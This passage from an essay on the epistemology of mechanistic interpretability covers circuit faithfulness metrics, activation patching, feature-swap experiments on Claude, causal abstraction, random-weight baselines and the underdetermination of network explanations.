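Anyone who had relied on deletion alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Suppose that a head contributes 3 of a logit difference of 3.5, and that a backup adds 2.8 once the head is gone. Deleting the head then lowers the total only to 3.3. The experiment measures the head's contribution minus whatever replaces it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the compensation varies from one input to another, so researchers cannot correct for it by a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network,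 but did not test this.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests the whole circuit in three ways. The faithfulness test replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages from the three-name sentences, and the circuit retains 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. The minimality test shows that every head in the circuit makes a difference of at least 1 per cent once suitable other heads are deleted. The completeness test deletes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two still behave alike. They do when the deleted heads are a random set or one whole group, but a computer search for the worst sets found some that left the two 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

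A smaller circuit without the backup heads came closer to the full model on the faithfulness test than the larger circuit did, with a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.46. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

### One circuit, several scores

Researchers who remove a component have to replace its activation with another value, which can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's activation on one other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested how much this and similar choices affect the name circuit's score of 87 per cent.

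| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut single connections instead of whole heads | higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | lower |
| Make the replacement at every token position | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | higher |

The last change can affect the score substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent when the averages are compared. Its scores on the separate sentences are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. In the real data, the scores for individual sentences varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of them.

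*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a logit difference of 4.11 for the same circuit when activations from altered prompts replace those outside it, compared with 3.55 for the full model. That would be a score of about 116 per cent.

Miller and colleagues don't think any single replacement value is the correct one. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information specific to a sentence and the information that is the same in every sentence, such as that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average preserves the shared information. The two tests therefore require the circuit to do different tasks, and a score means little unless the researcher says which task was tested.

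In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem when they tested the circuit on sentences that repeat both names. On these sentences, a model that discards every repeated name has no name left to output.

| Sentence | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
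| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit succeeded where its own algorithm should fail, and outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way they tested the circuit. To isolate it, they had to cut every connection outside it, including those that would have carried information about the second "Mary" to the repetition-detecting heads. These heads could then detect only the repetition of "John", which is always the wrong answer.

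When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with some extra connections. The list of heads therefore held up better than the three-step account of what those heads do.

### Replacing Texas with California

Anthropic's study of the Dallas prompt relied less on deletion. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a substitute for the MLPs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model's own neurons are hard to interpret. The substitute has about 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and is trained to match the MLPs' output as closely as possible. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction for the features' remaining errors, so that the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

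With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is easy to calculate, so Lindsey and colleagues could draw a graph of which features influence which. They pruned the graph and grouped similar features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

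A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, which might reach the same answer in another way, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. They recorded the "California" features on a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and added the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Adding features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta", and features for China produced "Beijing".

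This is much better evidence for an intermediate step than a deletion would be, because the swap had to produce one particular new answer out of all the words the model could have produced. As in Hodgkin and Huxley's reversal test, the researchers could predict the result, although here they used a list of capitals rather than a theory of networks.

The swap leaves one rival explanation, which is that the "California" features promote "Sacramento" directly, without any step that looks up a capital. Researchers could test this by adding the same features to a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the features represent the state, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

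Craver's fourth condition matters here too. Lindsey and colleagues had to add the features more strongly when the new place was not an American state. The further they exceed the features' normal strength, the less we can learn from the result about what the model normally does.

The Dallas prompt is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs copy their attention patterns from the original model, so they do not show why a head attends to one word and not another. Using the substitute also means assuming that sparse features describe the model well, so this method still relies on some theory.

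### From an effect to a role

*Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels. Suppose researchers want to know why a model refuses harmful requests. They may find that certain activations predict refusal, which is an association. They may find that changing those activations makes refusal more or less common on a set of prompts, which is the effect of an intervention. Or they may claim that, on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse, which is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable at present.

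That seems too pessimistic for a network that researchers can rerun on the same prompt with only that change. But Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers must also specify what stays fixed. For example, the claim that GPT-2 small needs its name movers is true or false depending on whether the backup heads can change their activity in response. If they can, deleting the name movers reduces the logit difference by 5 per cent. If researchers hold the backup heads at their usual activity, the reduction should be far larger.

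Joshi and colleagues add that when intervening on a component produces an effect, other components might also be able to produce it, and the effect might not appear on other prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

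Running more interventions helps only if they can separate the rival hypotheses. In the earlier calculation, a mechanism without support from theory started with a probability of 0.1, and an overlooked rival that predicted the same result had a quarter of the remaining 0.9, or 0.225. Suppose that researchers run hundreds of experiments and eliminate every other possibility, but that both of these hypotheses predict every result equally well. The mechanism's probability then rises to

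0.1 / (0.1 + 0.225) ≈ 0.31

and stays there. To raise it further, they need an experiment on which the two hypotheses disagree, as Wang and colleagues had when they changed the position of a name without changing the name. Thinking of the rival is the difficult part, and a background theory would help with it.

### Writing the assumptions down

Economists usually have to state the assumptions under which their data would show that one thing causes another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Researchers would state whether a paper makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim and list the assumptions. They would also test at least one assumption, or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions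 failed.

Activation patching relies on three assumptions. The first is that the chosen components include every route by which the model produces the behaviour. The second is that patching does not open a route that is normally idle. The third is that the measure, such as the logit difference, captures the behaviour that the researchers care about. In the name circuit, the backup heads show why the first assumption needs checking.

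Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing an activation along a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. As a simple example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which name is correct, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) represents the name, and copies the activation's component along it from a run with (−1, 0) into a run with (1, 0), which gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second number has changed, so the diagonal seems to control the choice of name, even though neither number affects that choice in normal use.

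Lin and Liu also audited 30 published papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. A separate audit of the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated section, although six papers discussed some of their assumptions. In the larger audit, the coders judged that between 19 and 26 papers, depending on how disagreements between coders were settled, used a score such as faithfulness as though it established a cause.

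Some researchers may worry that such lists would become a formality. Lin and Liu accept the risk and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. A list lets other researchers see what to test, though it does not make the assumptions true. Hodgkin and Huxley had to assume that choline was inert, and because they said so, readers could check the evidence.

### Networks with a known algorithm

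Meselson and Stahl tested their centrifuge method on viral DNA before they relied on it. Interpretability researchers can similarly test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. They can make such a network with Tracr, a program that translates a short piece of code into the weights of a small transformer. They can also train a network while penalising it whenever an intervention on a chosen part does not have the effect that a given algorithm implies.

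*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses two Tracr networks to check a set of strict tests for circuits. An ideal circuit should be equivalent to the full model, so that each does better than the other on about half of the inputs. Once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be independent of the full model's. The circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary connections.

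| Circuit | Equivalent | Independent | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | no | yes | yes |
| Naming the next variable in a piece of documentation | no | no | yes |
| Choosing a later year | no | no | no |
| Choosing the indirect object | no | no | no |

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass. A "yes" for equivalence or independence means only that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. Despite failing, the name circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's own connections with little effect.

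Even when the algorithm is known, there is not always a single correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr network that reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing the signal with zero removes the position information and the network fails. In an earlier study, three automatic methods for finding circuits all seemed to make mistakes. The methods relied on signals from other inputs, while the reference circuits assumed replacement with zero. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the methods and had all three methods test single connections, the methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

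This kind of calibration helps find faults in a method, but it gives less reason to trust the method on a large language model, which may differ from the test network in ways that matter. A Tracr network is tiny and carries out one program. It was not trained, so it could not have developed backup heads, and it does not share its components among thousands of tasks. Networks trained to follow a known algorithm are more realistic, but their training forces them to divide the work the way the researchers chose.

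The earlier formula for borrowed support applies to instruments as well. Suppose that a method gives the right circuit 95 per cent of the time on test networks. If researchers put the chance that a large model is similar enough at only 0.4, and think the method would be right half the time otherwise, their confidence in its answer should be

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.68

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, and the other four came from smaller networks. Two circuits are too few to establish a trend, but later work on larger models also gives reason for caution. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a model with at least 28 layers. A circuit of 79 heads kept only about 60 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact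 model, but it was larger than the circuits researchers usually hope to find.

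## Why several mechanisms can fit the same network

When several incompatible hypotheses fit all the available evidence, philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. Underdetermination can occur in any science, but interpretability researchers can measure how serious it is in networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

### Two algorithms in four units

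XOR is the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two digits, A and B, is 1. One algorithm works out whether at least one digit is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "A without B" and "B without A", and answers 1 if either is true. An invented network with four hidden units shows how both can fit:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

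h₃ = ReLU(A − B)

h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers 1 if the score is above 0.5, and it gets all four cases right:

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher deletes h₃ and h₄. The remaining circuit still gets every answer right. It fits the first algorithm, since h₁ is above zero when at least one digit is 1 and h₂ is above zero only when both are. Another researcher deletes h₁ and h₂, and the remaining circuit is equally accurate but fits the second algorithm. Each circuit has two units, so neither researcher can claim to have found the simpler one.

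Experiments on the whole network would correct them both. When both digits are 0, raising h₃ to 1 changes the answer to 1, which would not happen if the network relied on h₁ and h₂ alone. Raising h₁ to 1 has the same effect, so the network does not rely on h₃ and h₄ alone either. It runs both algorithms and adds the results, and each can compensate when the other is disabled, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

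### Checking every circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on XOR and similar tasks and counted the explanations that fit. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first searched for circuits by testing every possible one with all the other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that still got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output agreed with the neuron's activation. This one network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each and 45,543 in all.

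They also searched in the other direction, starting with the two XOR algorithms described above and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one placement.

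Many of these explanations are not serious rivals, though. In one circuit from a second example network, the last neuron receives two signals, u and v. The possible inputs produce only three combinations of these signals, and the neuron should output 1 only when u is 0 and v is 1. Both "not u" and "v and not u" fit. They differ only when u and v are both 0, which no input produces, but a researcher could find out which is right by forcing both signals to 0. Similarly, 4 of the 56 possible formulas for XOR fitted this network, but all four amount to "at least one but not both". Two of them differ only in swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for the intermediate steps, and the other two repeat a step unnecessarily.

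Better counting would therefore shrink the problem but not remove it, because the main example did contain two different algorithms. The number of explanations also fell as networks learned more tasks, up to four logic gates at once, with no clear further fall at five or six. Language models learn far more tasks than that, but they also have far more components, and nobody can list all their circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

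### Scoring an algorithm by swapping activations

Deleting a network's components is a fairly weak test of whether the network implements a given algorithm. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. An algorithm meets it if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

Researchers measure this with interchange intervention accuracy, a score based on activation patching. They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and a part of the network that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables. They patch that part's activation from the source run into the base run, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The score is the proportion of input pairs on which they match.

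In the four-unit network, suppose h₁ holds the variable "at least one digit is 1". With 1, 0 as the base and 0, 0 as the source, the swap makes the variable false, so the algorithm outputs 0. In the network, h₁ falls to 0 but h₃ is still 1, so the output stays at 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the network's output matches the first algorithm's 14 times when h₁ is swapped and 16 times when h₂ is swapped. It matches the second algorithm's 13 times for each of that algorithm's two variables. Unlike the deletions, the swaps therefore show that neither algorithm fully describes the network.

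Two algorithms can still both get a perfect score. For example, a network might first work out "at least one" and "both", and also copy A. If "at least one" is true and "both" is false, it uses the copy of A to decide between "A without B" and "B without A". It then answers 1 if either is true. The first algorithm perfectly matches the earlier stage, and the second perfectly matches the later one. The two descriptions are compatible because they describe successive steps, but a researcher who tested only one might think it was complete. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

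Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own unit. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that solved a task comparing two pairs of objects. No set of its units matched the variables of the expected algorithm, but the researchers found a match after rotating the activation space. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a map φ from the activations to new coordinates. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations. They must decide in advance which kinds of map to allow for φ.

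### Any algorithm in any network

If φ can be any reversible map, the test rules out almost nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.

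The proof uses a sufficiently complicated map as a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation vector, the map can assign each vector the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. It can also make each swap produce a vector that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map contains the algorithm regardless of what the network does.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a computer can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of choosing the right one of two names. Their algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the name that the sentence repeats. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm scored 100 per cent on models whose weights were still random. This goes beyond the theorem, because these models could not do the task at all. The largest model, with 410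 million parameters, began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent at every step.

A further experiment makes the result less alarming. The map scored low on test sentences containing names that were absent from its training data, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names. A researcher who ran this test would have discovered the problem.

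Philosophers have had a similar debate about physical objects. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping counts, almost anything implements almost any computation. Searle gave the example of the wall behind him running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's steps. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which mappings we allow, and they think we should choose those mappings based on what we want from computational explanations.

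Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes lookup tables, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". A linear map can describe the same activation by g and n − g. If a researcher starts from a sentence about one man and swaps in the g from a sentence about one woman while holding n − g fixed, n must change from −1 to 1. The model then writes "are", as though the subject's gender controlled the verb.

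In this example the mistake is easy to spot because the model normally writes "is" after "the woman". It would be harder to notice if the false algorithm gave the right answers in ordinary use. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds such spurious features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

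In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights from probes, sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits and causal abstraction. The paper proposes a simple safeguard, which is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

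p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The test requires no retraining, so it is practical even on large models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on randomised ones. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. In a small Pythia model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's representations of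 the words, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Probes on the output of the last randomised layer accounted for about 38 per cent, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

These results are consistent with BERT having information about sentiment. Even a random network preserves enough information about a review's words for a probe to guess whether the reviewer liked the film. Comparing BERT with a random network separates what BERT has computed from what was already in its input, which a comparison with chance cannot do.

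The paper calls the randomised comparison a low bar, because an explanation can pass it while competing explanations remain. More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report how uncertain the result is and, if several explanations fit equally well, list them all. After the deletion experiments on the four-unit network, for instance, the right report would have been that either pair of units is enough to produce the answers.

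### What rules out rivals

Allowing only linear maps rules out many rival mechanisms. In the experiment with Pythia, a linear map's score stayed low in the untrained model and rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Researchers need independent evidence for this, because a search confined to linear maps, like a sparse autoencoder, already assumes linear encoding. If the network encodes one of the variables nonlinearly, the restriction may exclude the true algorithm and leave a false one with the best score. The evidence that networks represent features linearly is substantial but mixed, as the circles for days of the week showed.

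Simplicity also could not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more node. How simple an explanation is also depends on which operations count as basic. XOR takes several steps with AND, OR and NOT, but only one if XOR is itself a basic operation. Similarly, researchers thought that networks multiply in a complicated way until they analysed the same networks with a different set of waves.

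Trained networks may not be as simple as they could be. Training rewards right answers, and GPT-2 small has backup heads that a simpler model could do without. Some evidence points the other way, such as the networks that represented separate beliefs about five processes in about ten dimensions when they had room for many more. If researchers understood when training favours simplicity and when it favours redundancy, they would know when to trust a simple explanation.

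Evidence from training can also favour one mechanism over another. The linear map's score rose along with Pythia's performance, which might mean that the map had found what the model was learning. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this interpretation but say they cannot justify it formally. It assumes that a mechanism develops in step with the ability it produces. In the network that learned modular addition, however, the general method was forming long before performance on new sums improved. A researcher looking for a component that appeared at the same time as the ability could have picked the wrong one.

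Linearity, simplicity and arguments from training therefore serve as background theories. Each adds a general claim about trained networks to the evidence from the network being studied, much as Hodgkin and Huxley added Nernst's equation to their measurements. This is legitimate, but any support a mechanism gets this way depends on the general claim, so that claim has to meet the same conditions as any other background theory.

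Testing predictions on new inputs requires much less theory. Researchers can observe that the flexible maps failed on unfamiliar names without assuming anything about how networks encode features. But ordinary inputs can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers, and XOR has only four inputs. Unusual inputs may not help either. If both digits are 0.5, the circuit of h₁ and h₂ gives a score of 1 and the circuit of h₃ and h₄ gives 0, but neither algorithm implies anything about inputs of 0.5. Researchers then need an intervention for which the two algorithms imply different results, such as raising h₃.

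Random baselines also require few assumptions, mainly that randomising the weights destroys the mechanism. They expose explanations that fit only because the method is flexible enough to fit anything, but they cannot show which of two algorithms is correct when both do better than the baseline.

How much background theory researchers need thus depends on which experiments they can run. In the four-unit network, raising two units one at a time was enough, without any theory of networks. A large language model has too many combinations of components to try, and a backup may become active only on certain prompts. Researchers therefore have to decide which rival mechanisms to take seriously and which interventions might separate them. The strength of their evidence depends on choosing well, as the earlier calculation with an overlooked rival showed.

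### One true algorithm or many

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability researchers should find it. They can take some encouragement from the four-unit network, where better experiments ruled out both incomplete accounts. They can say that underdetermination comes from the limits of the evidence collected so far, not from the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Realists therefore have more reason than non-realists to worry about rival explanations.

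Realists have a harder time explaining how an algorithm can be true of a network that sometimes departs from it. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares pairs of objects correctly, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as alike. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly, but if the network were following that algorithm, it would not be making a mistake. Anyone who says the network misrepresents the pair has to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well.

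Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition. On a pluralist view of this kind, the right way to divide up a system depends partly on what one wants to explain. This is plausible for the network that computed XOR in stages, where a researcher could reasonably describe either stage. Pluralism helps less with the counts from small networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose the same, which was to explain how one network produces one set of outputs. Some of their explanations also contradict each other about whether a particular intervention, such as raising h₃, changes the answer, and that does not depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

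Ayonrinde and Jaburi would rank the surviving explanations by their virtues. One of these, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, which means that changing an explanation's details would stop it from fitting. Explanations of the circuit in which the last neuron could equally be "not u" or "v and not u" do badly by this standard, which correctly exposes a detail that the evidence does not support. But virtues cannot settle every case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies a single digit to two identical units and answers 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right answers, and exchanging the two changes nothing, so no virtue could be a reason to prefer an explanation that mentions only the first unit to one that mentions only the second. Intervening on each unit separately shows that the network uses both.

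The objection to Lipton's "lovely" explanations, that a hypothesis can be attractive without being likely, also applies to virtues such as simplicity and scope. Fit with background theory is the clearest exception, but it is the virtue interpretability researchers are least able to assess.

Some researchers are content with explanations that let them predict and control a network. When Makelov and colleagues showed that interventions can work through directions a model does not normally use, the developers of distributed alignment search replied, in part, that their explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and could be used to change it. Méloux and colleagues compare underdetermined explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

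That attitude is reasonable as long as the rival accounts make the same predictions about everything one intends to do. Physicists can prove that the two versions of mechanics always make the same predictions, but nobody has such a proof for two circuits that have passed the same tests. Suppose someone wants to stop the four-unit network from computing XOR and knows only about the circuit of h₃ and h₄. That circuit predicts the network's answers perfectly, but deleting it won't change them.
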